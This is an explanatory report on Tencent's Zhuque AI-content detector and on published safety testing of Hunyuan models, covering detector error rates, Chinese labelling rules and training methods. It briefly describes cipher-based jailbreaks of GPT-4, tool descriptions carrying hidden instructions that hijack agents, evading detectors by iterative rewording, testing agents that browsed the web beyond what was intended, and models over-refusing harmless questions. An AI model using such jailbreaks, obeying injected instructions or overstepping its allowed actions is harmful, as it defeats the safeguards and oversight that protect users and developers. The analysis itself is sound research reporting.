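Tencent already has much of what it needs to evaluate Hunyuan this way. Atuin can run on different models, and Xuanwu published its results with GLM-5.2 only 15 days after those with GLM-5.1, so testing Hunyuan would probably take only weeks.

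## How does Zhuque's AI-content detector work, and when is it wrong?

Zhuque's AI detector estimates whether a machine made a text, picture or video. Its verdicts are much harder to check than the flaws Atuin finds, which anyone can confirm by running the input that triggers them. Often only the person who submitted an item to the detector knows how it was made.

### From cleaning data to a paid service

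Tencent introduced the detector on 17 January 2025, at first for text and images, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Launches AI-Generated Content Detection Tools for Images and Text*. Zhuque originally built it to improve the data Tencent used to train Hunyuan. Developers try to keep AI-generated material out of training data because a model trained on other models' output can copy their mistakes and produce less varied output.

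A detector that filters training data can make many mistakes and still be useful. If it discards 5% of the human-written pages, the developers lose some good material, but no author is harmed. A teacher who relies on the same detector to check essays would falsely accuse 5% of the honest students.

Pandaily places the lab under Tencent's "Hunyuan Security team", while the lab says it belongs to the Security Platform Department. Zhuque may have had a second role at the time, or Pandaily may have misunderstood which team the lab belonged to. Either way, this is one of the few documented cases of a security lab building something for Hunyuan's developers. Pandaily doesn't report how much data the filter removed.

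By July 2025, the free version also accepted videos and material in several languages, according to Product Hunt's *Tencent Zhuque AI Detection Assistant* (2025). *PhantomHunter* (2025), a paper on detecting text from privately adapted models, reports that it allowed only 20 requests a day that year.

Businesses can now also pay to use the detector. Tencent Cloud's *Calling the Zhuque AIGC Detection Model*, a guide for programmers updated in August 2026, explains how to send it text and images. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can use it, and they pay for each use. Images must be larger than 300 by 300 pixels and no bigger than 10 megabytes. The guide gives no minimum length for text.

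Tencent Cloud also sells a text-moderation service that estimates whether a text is AI-made. According to Tencent Cloud's *文本内容安全服务*, it accepts up to 10,000 characters of Chinese or English. The documentation doesn't mention Zhuque, so it's unclear whether the two services share a model.

### What the score means

Zhuque divides each text a customer sends into segments and labels each one as human, AI or suspected AI. It also returns two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of the text suspected of being AI-written, and the other is the network's confidence that a machine wrote the whole text.

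The share of a text flagged as AI-generated can differ greatly from the detector's confidence score. If three of ten equal paragraphs look strongly machine-made, the share is 0.3, although the confidence for those three may be very high. A confidence of 0.3 would mean that the network rates the text as more likely human-written. Tencent Cloud describes both numbers in almost the same words, as a likelihood that the text is AI-generated, so customers could easily confuse them.

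The guide calls the second number "softmax" confidence, after a standard formula that turns a network's raw scores into numbers adding up to 1. With only two possible answers, and raw scores a for AI and h for human, it would be:

confidence = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eʰ)

If a is 2.55 higher than h, the confidence is 0.93. A confidence of 0.93 means a 93% chance that a machine wrote the text only if about 93% of the texts that get this score are machine-made. Developers have to test for this property, called calibration, and the guide reports no such test.

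In the guide's own example, Zhuque gives the two words "hello world" a confidence of 0.93 and labels all of the text as suspected AI. Programmers have typed that phrase to try out new software for decades. Nobody could tell from two words who wrote them, so a well-designed detector would return no verdict. The example may be there only to show the format of a reply, but according to the guide, its examples come from tests on the live system.

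For a picture, the detector returns a single number. The guide's example is 0.1484, which suggests a real picture, but the guide doesn't give customers a cutoff between real and AI-generated pictures.

### How detectors tell machines from people

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its text tends to look unsurprising to another language model. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

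perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A text has a perplexity of 2 if every word has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every word has a probability of 0.1. Detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Early detectors combined it with burstiness, which measures how much the length and structure of sentences vary. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗*, published by China's Science and Technology Daily, that such tools often misjudged scholars with a strict style and people writing English as a second language.

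Detectors can also mistake famous texts for machine writing. Texts in a language model's training data are unusually predictable to it, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested extracts from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

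Developers of trained classifiers instead collect many human and AI texts, label them, and train a network to tell the two apart. The results depend heavily on which texts they collect. Pangram, an American detection company, has AI write "mirror" versions of real texts and retrains its detector on the ones it is likely to get wrong, according to Zhang.

A detector can check pictures for traces left by the program that generated them. *人工智能生成图像检测技术综述*, a Fudan University survey by Li, Qian and Zhang, sorts the methods by the evidence they use. Some examine the pixels directly. Others examine the picture's frequencies, its mix of coarse and fine patterns, where a generator may leave regular repetitions that no camera produces. Others reuse networks that other developers trained for general image recognition, and a few apply fixed rules. All of these methods have difficulty because generators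 differ widely and people compress, crop or edit pictures after making them.

A watermark has to be added by the model that generates the text. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model slightly favours the words in one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In ordinary text, about 100 of 200 words would come from the favoured half, and the chance of finding 130 or more is less than one in 10,000. The developer can therefore calculate in advance how often the test will wrongly flag ordinary text. The method can't detect text from a model that doesn't add a watermark, and heavy rewriting can erase the watermark.

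### What Tencent has disclosed about its method

Pandaily's launch report gives the fullest public description of Zhuque's image detector. The detector looks for scenes that defy common sense, such as a dog with wings, and for visible and hidden watermarks. It also looks for traces that people can't see, such as dense bright spots that appear in textures when the picture's colour settings are changed. The lab trained it on 1.4 million AI-made and genuine examples.

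An impossible subject, such as a winged dog, is weak evidence that an image is AI-generated. Painters and people with photo-editing software also make impossible scenes, and an AI-generated picture of an ordinary dog contains no such clue. Hidden traces are more promising but can disappear when a generator improves, so the lab has to keep adding examples. According to SourceForge's listing, *Zhuque AI Detection Assistant*, the training set contains millions of images and videos, including photographs, paintings, posters and films, and the tool decides whether an item is fully AI-generated or human-made. Neither answer fits a real photograph with an AI-made sky.

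Zhuque trained its text detector on human and AI writing, and the detector measures the "overlap" between a text and the output of AI models. DNA-GPT, a published detection method, cuts a text in two, asks a model to continue the first half and compares the result with the real second half. Zhuque may do something similar, but Pandaily's description is too vague to tell. Nothing in the launch report indicates that Zhuque uses perplexity or looks for watermarks in text.

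Tencent has not published how many texts it used to train the detector or which models wrote the AI-generated ones. Tencent Zhuque Lab claims to "accurately identify" AI-generated content but gives no accuracy figure. A search in October 2026 of the lab's site, Tencent Cloud's documentation, product listings, press reports and research papers on detection found no error rate from Tencent and no independent test of Zhuque.

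The daily limit partly explains the lack of tests. *PhantomHunter* compared several commercial detectors but left Zhuque out because of the limit. At 20 requests a day, checking 1,000 texts one at a time takes 50 days. The paid service removes this obstacle for researchers whose institution has an Enterprise plan.

### Tests on Chinese text

The best available evidence therefore comes from tests of other detectors on Chinese text. Chinese has no spaces between words and its writers use many idioms, so methods developed for English often work poorly on it. To address this, *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 128,610 texts. People wrote 12,997 of them, and nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance wrote the rest. The study did not include texts from Hunyuan or test Zhuque. The detectors it tested were published research methods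 and general language models asked to judge the texts.

The benchmark's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows six of the fourteen research methods, each tested without training on the benchmark.

| Detector | Type | Film reviews | Exam essays | Online answers | News | Academic writing |
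|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPD | Statistical | 0.886 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| ReMoDetect | Trained | 0.973 | 0.873 | 0.976 | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| ImBD | Trained | 0.876 | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.806 |
| Log-Likelihood | Statistical | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.934 | 0.737 | 0.733 |
| RADAR | Trained | 0.829 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.517 |
| RoBERTa-large | Trained | 0.612 | 0.539 | 0.526 | 0.370 | 0.406 |

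RoBERTa-large, a detector that OpenAI trained on its early GPT models, did worse than guessing on news because it usually rated human articles as more machine-like than AI ones. Academic writing, where a wrong verdict can lead to someone losing a degree, was among the harder subjects for most detectors.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.915 can still miss many AI texts when few false positives are allowed. If the scores of human and AI texts follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 62% of AI texts at a 5% false positive rate and about 35% at a 1% rate.

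Trained detectors go out of date as new models appear. Qing and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large on text from seven of the nine models, and its AUROC for academic writing by Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose from 0.369 to 0.991. Retraining also helped with the two models left out, though slightly less. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was the hardest to detect, and the researchers attributed this to its more coherent writing. All nine models are from 2025 or earlier, so a detector that did well in this test might still struggle with models from 2026. Zhuque's users can't tell when the lab last retrained its text detector or on what.

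Edited drafts are even harder to detect. For *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used six models to produce 240,539 variants of 5,000 human texts in Chinese. In the simplest variants, the model continued a text from its first 30 tokens. In the others, it filled gaps, rewrote the human text or worked from a prompt of varying detail. The average AUROC of 17 detectors was 12% lower on these mixed texts than on the continuations. The results do not include Zhuque.

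RADAR's score fell the most, by 44%, but it had barely beaten guessing before. BLOOMZ-3B, a trained detector, had a more worrying drop, from 0.979 on the continuations to 0.668 on human texts that a model had only lightly polished. BLOOMZ-3B also scored 0.998 when a model wrote from a bare description of the task, but 0.771 when the prompt also supplied the main points and the conventions of the genre. A student who gives a chatbot detailed notes is therefore harder to catch than one who types in only the essay question.

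Accuracy also depends on the subject. Legal writing was the easiest to judge, and literature and news were generally harder, but a detector trained on online answers judged only 61.8% of legal texts correctly.

Zhuque also labels individual segments of a text. Yang, Luo and colleagues tested two research systems on this task and found that both struggled. One had to find the point where a model took over from a human writer, and it found no such point in 70.9% of cases when AI had replaced only the last 15% to 35% of the text.

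### Cut-offs and short texts

A detector's false positive rate, the share of human-made items it wrongly calls AI-made, depends on the threshold its user sets. Its false negative rate, the share of AI-made items it misses, usually rises as the false positive rate falls. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) treats these two rates as the main things that buyers of detectors want to minimise.

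How often a detector wrongly flags human writing can depend heavily on its cut-off score. In figures reproduced by *Who Writes What* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT, which measures predictability, wrongly flagged 47.3% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. LLMDet still wrongly flagged 75.3% at 0.95. Without such figures for Zhuque, a school can't know whether 50% or 1% of honest students would score 0.6 or higher.

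Detectors tend to make more mistakes on short texts because they average weak evidence from many words. If the words were independent, random variation in the average would shrink with the square root of their number, so the average for a 50-word extract would vary about 4.5 times as much as for a 1,000-word essay. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) measured the effect of length in Kazakh, a language that the detectors' developers had not trained them for. Fakespot, a public detector, wrongly flagged 25.5% of human passages but 87.6% of 50-word human extracts. After their cut-offs were set using Kazakh texts, the statistical detectors wrongly flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of human texts, but they missed much of the AI text.

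Commercial detectors have done better in some tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested Pangram and two rivals on human writing, AI text from a short prompt, and AI imitations of particular authors. Pangram flagged none of 495 human texts, according to Zhang, but some of the imitations got past the detectors. Zero errors in 495 texts implies a false positive rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Pangram claims 0.0041% for English. An outsider would need to test about 73,000 human texts with no false positives to confirm a rate that low.

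A smaller study tested four detectors on 160 academic papers, according to NPR. Pangram recognised AI in 37 of the 40 papers that mixed human and AI writing, and in 37 of the 40 in which a person had rewritten AI text. With so few papers, its true rate for either kind could be from about 80% to 98%. These results show that a detector can be good, but not whether Zhuque is, because the two programs are different and have different training data.

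### Why a third of the accused may be innocent

A text detector raises many false alarms when few students cheat, just as A.I.G's skill scanner would in a marketplace with few harmful skills. For example, if 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 essays correctly and 45 wrongly. A third of the 135 students flagged would be innocent.

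The 5% rate is a share of the honest students, while the one-third is a share of the accused. Mixing them up leads teachers to believe that a flagged student is 95% certain to have cheated. With the same detector, the share depends on how common cheating is:

| AI-written essays among 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
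| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

Lowering the false positive rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If the detector flagged only 1% of the 900 honest essays, it would accuse 9 innocent students along with the 90 guilty ones.

Yang, Luo and colleagues found that statistical detectors tend to fail on the same kinds of text because they all rely on the predictions of language models. If one detector misclassifies an essay because of its plain, formal style, a second probably will too. A second detector is therefore a weaker check than it would be if the two made their mistakes independently. In that case, both would flag only about 2 of the 900 honest essays, but still 81 of the 100 AI ones.

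Evidence about how the student worked is better. Pangram itself advises schools to look at drafts, notes and a document's edit history, according to Zhang. This evidence is more independent of the score, since a student's prose style doesn't affect whether earlier drafts exist.

### Chinese disputes

In spring 2025 many Chinese universities introduced AI checks for final-year theses, some for the first time. Haixia Dushi Bao (2025), a newspaper in Fujian province, reported that limits on the "AI rate" varied by subject. One arts student in Henan typed a thesis word by word and still got a rate of 70%.

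Internet users responded by testing famous works. An extract from Zhu Ziqing's 1927 essay *Moonlight over the Lotus Pond* scored 62.88%, and one from Liu Cixin's science-fiction story *The Wandering Earth* scored 52.88%. *AI率“超标”加重“毕业焦虑* (2025), a newspaper report from May, attributes both scores to a commonly used thesis-checking system but does not name it. It also reports 100% for Wang Bo's seventh-century *Preface to the Pavilion of Prince Teng*, again without naming a tool.

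A Tang dynasty preface can't have been written by AI, so that score was wrong, but it is less clear what the error implies for an ordinary student. Chinese schoolchildren learn these works by heart and copies are all over the internet, so they probably appeared many times in language models' training data, which would make them highly predictable to the models. A new thesis wouldn't be predictable for that reason. Better evidence against the tools comes from a student at a law university, who complained in the same report that they had marked students' names, classes and student numbers as AI-generated.

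A more recent dispute involves a named tool, the AI check of CNKI, China's largest database of academic papers. Qilu Evening News's *同一段论文没改动，5天后复测检出AI特征* (2026) describes a passage in which the check found signs of AI five days after an earlier test, although nobody had changed a word. The check also flagged authors' names, research funding details and traditional Chinese medicine prescriptions. An earlier investigation by the news site The Paper had found unstable results after CNKI upgraded its algorithm.

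An upgraded detector may give a different score because it is more accurate, but a student who passed on Monday and failed on Saturday can't tell which result was better. Many students pay for repeated checks.

A nursing student in Hong Kong failed a course in 2025 after a plagiarism detector flagged his project, and he lost his appeal. The Young Reporter's *AI detection tools spark false plagiarism fears among university students* does not name the detector, though the article later discusses Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use.

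The OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports harm beyond universities in China, where detection systems also mistook real people's videos for AI-made ones and people lost access to digital services as a result. The entry names no tool, and an AI wrote its summary, so its claims still need confirmation.

None of these reports mentions Zhuque, but this is only weak evidence in its favour, because a university that penalises students will mostly rely on the service it has chosen to check theses. A free tool with a daily limit is less likely to end up in an appeal.

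### How institutions use the scores

A limit on the AI rate, such as a 20% cap at a university, restricts how machine-like a text looks and does not limit how much AI a student may use. Zhang gives the example of Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the academic publisher Frontiers, who wrote an article herself, used AI only to polish it, and edited the result. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI, and the newer one 96%. Pangram explains that it judges a text in pieces and adds up the verdicts. The 96% therefore describes how machine-like the pieces look, and AI may have done a far smaller share of the work.

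Such limits also change how people write. Students reword their own sentences until the detector's score falls, and paid services now do this for them. People who did use AI can do the same with a detector's free version, changing a paragraph and checking the score until it falls, much as Keen's researchers fed pictures to the Tesla until the rain score rose. Twenty requests a day are enough for one essay. An error rate that a developer measured on unaltered AI text will be too low once people edit their texts to evade the detector.

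Two American cases that Zhang describes show a better and a worse use of a detector's score. The American Association for Cancer Research runs Pangram on its peer reviewers' reports. When one report looked suspicious, staff used the score only as the start of an inquiry and asked the reviewer, who admitted using AI. The publisher Hachette cancelled the US edition of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* after Pangram judged it 78% AI-generated, although Ballard denied using AI to write it. Hachette may have had other reasons for cancelling.

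Tencent Cloud recommends Zhuque for moderating content, checking originality and protecting copyright. A platform that uses it this way will want to act automatically, because no staff could read every post. Tencent Cloud's separate text-moderation service can already recommend blocking a text, letting it pass or sending it to a person, though the published example concerns drugs, not AI writing. Sending the text to a person is the only sensible option for a detector without a published error rate.

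### Labels and what they miss

China also requires AI companies to label the content their systems generate. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content in March 2025 with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 1 September.

The rules require two kinds of label. An explicit label is visible or audible, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is stored in metadata, the hidden information attached to a file, and records that the content is AI-made and which company provided it. The rules also encourage companies to add digital watermarks.

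Platforms that spread content have to check uploads and tell viewers what they find:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

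A detector like Zhuque is needed for the case in the last row because labels are easy to lose. Copying text out of a chatbot drops its metadata, as does taking a screenshot of a picture. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off the code that adds the label. A company may also supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, provided the company keeps a record for at least six months. The rules forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels, but this mainly deters people who would have been honest anyway.

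Someone could also forge an AI label on a genuine photograph of an accident to make people doubt it. If a detector then found no trace of AI, that would be useful evidence that the photograph is real, though weak if the detector's false negative rate is unknown.

The rules rank detection below metadata and a user's own declaration, so a detector's result counts only as a suspicion. This is more cautious than failing a university thesis over a detector's percentage score. Even so, if people upload nine million human-made items a day to a large platform and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the platform marks 90,000 genuine items a day as suspected AI.

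These labelling rules apply to Tencent both as a producer of content, through Hunyuan, and as a distributor, through WeChat. Tencent Cloud's guide to Zhuque mentions neither the rules nor WeChat, so it is unclear whether Tencent uses the detector to meet its obligations.

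## What safety work is documented for Tencent's Hunyuan models?

Chinese rules require a company to test a chatbot before the public can use it, so Tencent has probably tested Hunyuan for safety many times since 2023. It has published very little about those tests. Its papers on two earlier models, Hunyuan-Large and Hunyuan-A13B, contain a few sentences about them, and its web pages for Hy3 don't mention them. Tencent did not become more open about its safety testing until it released Hy4 in November 2026.

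### The tests behind a launch

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers of services for the public in China to keep their models from producing content that, for example, calls for the overthrow of the state, promotes terrorism or discriminates against people. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator. The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed this filing, but no test results.

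Tencent introduced Hunyuan on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after the measures took effect. At the launch, it claimed that Hunyuan made up facts 30% to 50% less often than leading open-source models, and that it had trained the model to recognise trick questions. Neither claim is a safety evaluation that outsiders could repeat.

The detailed test came later. In February 2024 TC260, the standards committee, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. Its main pass marks are:

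| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row is a good idea, because without it a company could pass by training a model to refuse anything that sounded sensitive. The requirement in the second row is weaker than it looks, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions concern one particular risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and a model that fails all ten loses only one percentage point.

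The document also tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for any of these risks, and no separate one for jailbreaks. Chinese developers therefore have a legal reason to measure political content, discrimination and needless refusals, but much less reason to measure these other risks.

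### What Tencent published with each model

Tencent released the weights of all the models in the table except Hy4, whose weights it promised for later.

| Model | Released | Safety measures described | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | Filter for toxic text; private data made anonymous | None in the main results |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 27 June 2025 | Safe replies chosen as training examples | None |
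| Hy3 preview | 23 April 2026 | None | None |
| Hy3 | 6 July 2026 | None | None |
| Hy4 | 4 November 2026 | Offensive hacking material left out of training | Report promised |

Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them to process any one word. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) reports that Tencent's developers filtered the training text by writing quality, educational value and toxicity. The paper says they also "anonymize all privacy-sensitive data and other harmful data". The words "other harmful data" may be a loose translation, because it is unclear how developers would anonymize something like instructions for making a poison.

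After this first stage, which teaches a model general knowledge, the developers trained Hunyuan-Large on more than a million example questions and answers. They list about ten skills that the examples covered, from mathematics to role-playing, but safety is not among them. They also say they place "great emphasis on data security" so that the model matches human values "under most circumstances". "Security" is probably a translation of *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", since protecting data from theft wouldn't affect a model's values. They don't specify the exceptions.

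The last stage used pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one not. This is how developers often teach a model to refuse. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is a refusal and the other is a harmful answer. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and G₂ is the same for the other reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. At the start, neither reply's probability has changed, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and the refusal becomes twice as likely while the harmful answer becomes half as likely, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

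But the loss would also fall to 0.22 if the refusal became half as likely and the harmful answer one-eighth as likely, because it depends only on how likely the two are relative to each other. The model would then give some third reply more often, which might be no better. Hunyuan-Large's developers prevented this by adding a second term to the loss that rewards the preferred reply directly. They present the term as a way to keep training stable and don't state how many of the pairs, if any, concerned harmful requests.

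Their main result tables contain no safety benchmark. Hunyuan-Large scored 8.3 on AlignBench, compared with 6.0 for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Despite its name, AlignBench is described by the developers themselves as mainly testing whether a model follows instructions and does what the user wants. A model that helped a user commit fraud could do well on it.

### One item in a list of twelve

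Hunyuan-A13B is smaller, with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Tencent released its weights on 27 June 2025 with the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report*. Tencent's *Hunyuan-7B-Instruct* (2025), a page about still smaller models released on 30 July 2025, describes a similar training strategy, so the safety work described in the report probably applies to those models too.

The report covers safety in one sentence, as the ninth of twelve areas in the final stage of training. The developers used "classifiers and refusal heuristics" to find pairs of safe responses, which they put into the sets of preferred and rejected replies. A classifier here is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. A refusal heuristic is a simple rule for spotting a refusal, probably by looking for phrases such as "I can't help with that".

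Such rules take little compute and work on millions of replies, but a rule that looks for an apology would accept a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. It could also favour an apology in answer to a harmless question. Tencent does not report how many replies its classifiers and rules misjudged or how often the finished model refused. The report compares A13B with other models on 21 benchmarks in each of its two modes, with and without long reasoning, but none of the benchmarks measures refusals or harmful answers.

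The report covers security in the narrow sense in more detail. To teach A13B to program, the developers ran its code in a sandbox that handled 36 programming languages and more than 1,000 programs at once. The sandbox was cut off from files and the network so that malicious code could do no damage. Langflow lacked this kind of isolation when it checked new components.

A13B's developers trained it as an agent by connecting it to real tools through MCP. They rewarded it for writing its request to the tool in the right format and for choosing the same tool and settings as a reference answer. Neither reward teaches the model to ignore a tool whose description contains hidden instructions. In September 2025, about three months after A13B came out, Zhuque listed several attacks of that kind among the ten most common MCP flaws. Tencent may have trained later models to ignore such tools.

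### Hy3: fewer errors, no safety section

In late January 2026, Tencent began rebuilding the systems it uses to train its models. It released the first resulting model, Hy3 preview, on 23 April and the full version on 6 July, less than six months after the work began (Tencent, 2026). Both versions have 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active.

Tencent's *Hy3 preview* and Tencent's later page for Hy3 are model cards, which describe a model to people who want to download it. Neither has a safety section, mentions red teaming or gives a refusal rate. No published safety evaluation of Hy3 was found in an August 2026 copy of its Hugging Face page or in Tencent's launch statement.

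The Hy3 card reports error rates from Tencent's own tests. The share of answers with invented facts fell from 12.5% to 5.4%, common-sense errors fell from 25.4% to 12.7%, and problems in long conversations fell from 17.4% to 7.9%. The developers achieved this partly by training the model to say when it lacks evidence. These improvements matter to users because a made-up legal citation or medicine dose can do harm. The card doesn't give the number or subjects of the test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the 5.4% rate would hold for medical questions. Greater accuracy also makes the model more reliable for people who want to misuse it.

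Tencent had the means to publish more about the safety of its models. It asked 270 experts to compare Hy3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in a blind test on tasks from their own work. Hy3 averaged 2.67 points out of 4 and GLM-5.1 averaged 2.51. A smaller panel could have judged replies to harmful requests in the same way.

Tencent also put Hy3 straight into products that act for their users. It runs in the office and coding agents WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, the chatbot Yuanbao, and Marvis, an assistant that manages files and diagnoses faults on a user's computer. It also answers customers for businesses on WeChat. In each of these products, Hy3 reads material that strangers may have written, which makes prompt injection possible. A published injection test of Hy3 would probably be more useful to those users than another coding score.

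### Hy4 and the missing hacking lessons

Tencent has made two more releases since July. On 28 August, Tencent (2026) released Hy4 preview, which has 770 billion parameters, and published its weights at the same time. The full Hy4 came out on 4 November, and Tencent (2026) promised its weights and "system cards", longer documents on a model's tests and risks, in "the coming days". A search of news coverage up to about 8 November found no report that either had been published. The search did not cover Hugging Face or Tencent's own site.

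For Hy4, Tencent describes a kind of safety measure it had not described before. Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report that Tencent restricted the model's cybersecurity training to defence, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. A shorter version of the story, Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, lists what the company filtered out: writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's consent).

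For a company that plans to publish its model's weights, filtering the training data makes more sense than teaching the model to refuse, though it can do both. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can quickly train the refusals away. Teaching the model what the filter left out is harder, because it also takes suitable data and skill.

However, attack and defence are hard to separate. Attackers have to find a flaw before they can exploit it, and Tencent kept the material on finding flaws. Defenders also need some of what Tencent removed, because they reverse engineer malware. Tencent's own security labs break into products as part of their work, so Hy4 may be less useful to them than an unfiltered model. A model can also learn a good deal about exploits from ordinary programming text, and Tencent has not published how it identified the material to remove or how much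 it removed.

The filter covers only hacking. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) also links the limits on cybersecurity data to harmful biological research, but such data has little bearing on biology. Accounts of the launch mention tests for biology but no filter. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*, Tencent ran the tests in-house and concluded that Hy4 raised no significant concern about cyberattacks.

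It is also unclear whether the filter applied to Hy4 preview. Its weights had been public for 68 days when Tencent announced the limits on the full model, and Tencent can't recall them. If the preview was trained on unfiltered data, an attacker could use it instead of the full model.

Outside pressure may explain part of the change. Sunil and Baptista note that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had limited its newest model's hacking abilities a month earlier. In October Tencent had also disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, though it said Hunyuan models were not involved.

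### Is Zhuque the "Hunyuan security team"?

A second source gives some support to Pandaily's description of Zhuque as part of a Hunyuan security team. An English summary of an article by Tencent Technical Engineering credits A.I.G to Tencent's "Mixed-Reality Security Team (Zhuque Lab)". This is probably a mistranslation, perhaps by a machine, of "Hunyuan security team". The Chinese terms for Hunyuan (混元) and mixed reality (混合现实) begin with the same character, and a mixed-reality team would have no reason to scan Ollama servers.

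Both texts seem to date from early 2025. Pandaily covered the detector's launch that January, and the summary mentions DeepSeek R1, released the same month, and describes a version of A.I.G that covered just over 30 components. The 2026 report on A.I.G and Tencent Zhuque Lab's own profile place the team in the Security Platform Department. A Chinese-language web search in November 2026 found no Tencent page that uses the Hunyuan label. Most likely, some of Zhuque's staff worked for Hunyuan for a time, or under a second name, while the lab stayed in its department.

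There is little evidence that the labs' work changed the Hunyuan models. The strongest candidate is the detector that Zhuque built to keep AI-written text out of Hunyuan's training data, but the two technical reports list their data filters without mentioning such a detector. Hunyuan-Large's developers also deliberately added AI-written text to get more mathematics, code and text in rarer languages. Other models generated nearly 1.5 trillion of the 7 trillion tokens in its first training stage, about a fifth. A detector could still have removed AI-written text from the other four-fifths, where it would be accidental and often of poor quality, but neither report shows what difference that would have made.

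Another faint clue is that *Hunyuan-TurboS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model from May 2025, lists a Yong Yang among its contributors. The A.I.G report spells the name of Yang Yong, who heads Zhuque's department, the same way. The name is so common in China that this could easily be a coincidence, and the list doesn't give people's roles.

According to Sunil and Baptista, Tencent says internal security specialists ran Hy4's safety tests but does not name a lab. Zhuque and Xuanwu are the obvious candidates, and the promised system card may show who ran the tests.

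The Hy3 pages don't mention Zhuque or A.I.G either. They recommend running the model on vLLM or SGLang, and much of the labs' recent work concerns flaws in those two programs. A ready-made SGLang command at the top of the page starts a server that listens on every network the machine belongs to and requires no password. Zhuque warned about the same setup in Ollama. The page for Hy3 preview has an almost identical command, so it is probably Hugging Face's template and not Tencent's advice. Tencent could still easily have added a warning beside it, based on what its own lab had learned.

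### Tencent AI Lab's work on refusals

Much of Tencent's published research on why models fail to refuse comes from Tencent AI Lab, the research group that helped write the 2020 threat matrix. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), its researchers and colleagues from universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen wrote harmful requests in ciphers and gave the model a few examples of how to converse in them. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 11 kinds of harm, in English and Chinese. Some ciphers worked against GPT-4 almost every time in several of these categories. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than ChatGPT because it was better at reading the ciphers. A.I.G's disguised requests exploit the same weakness.

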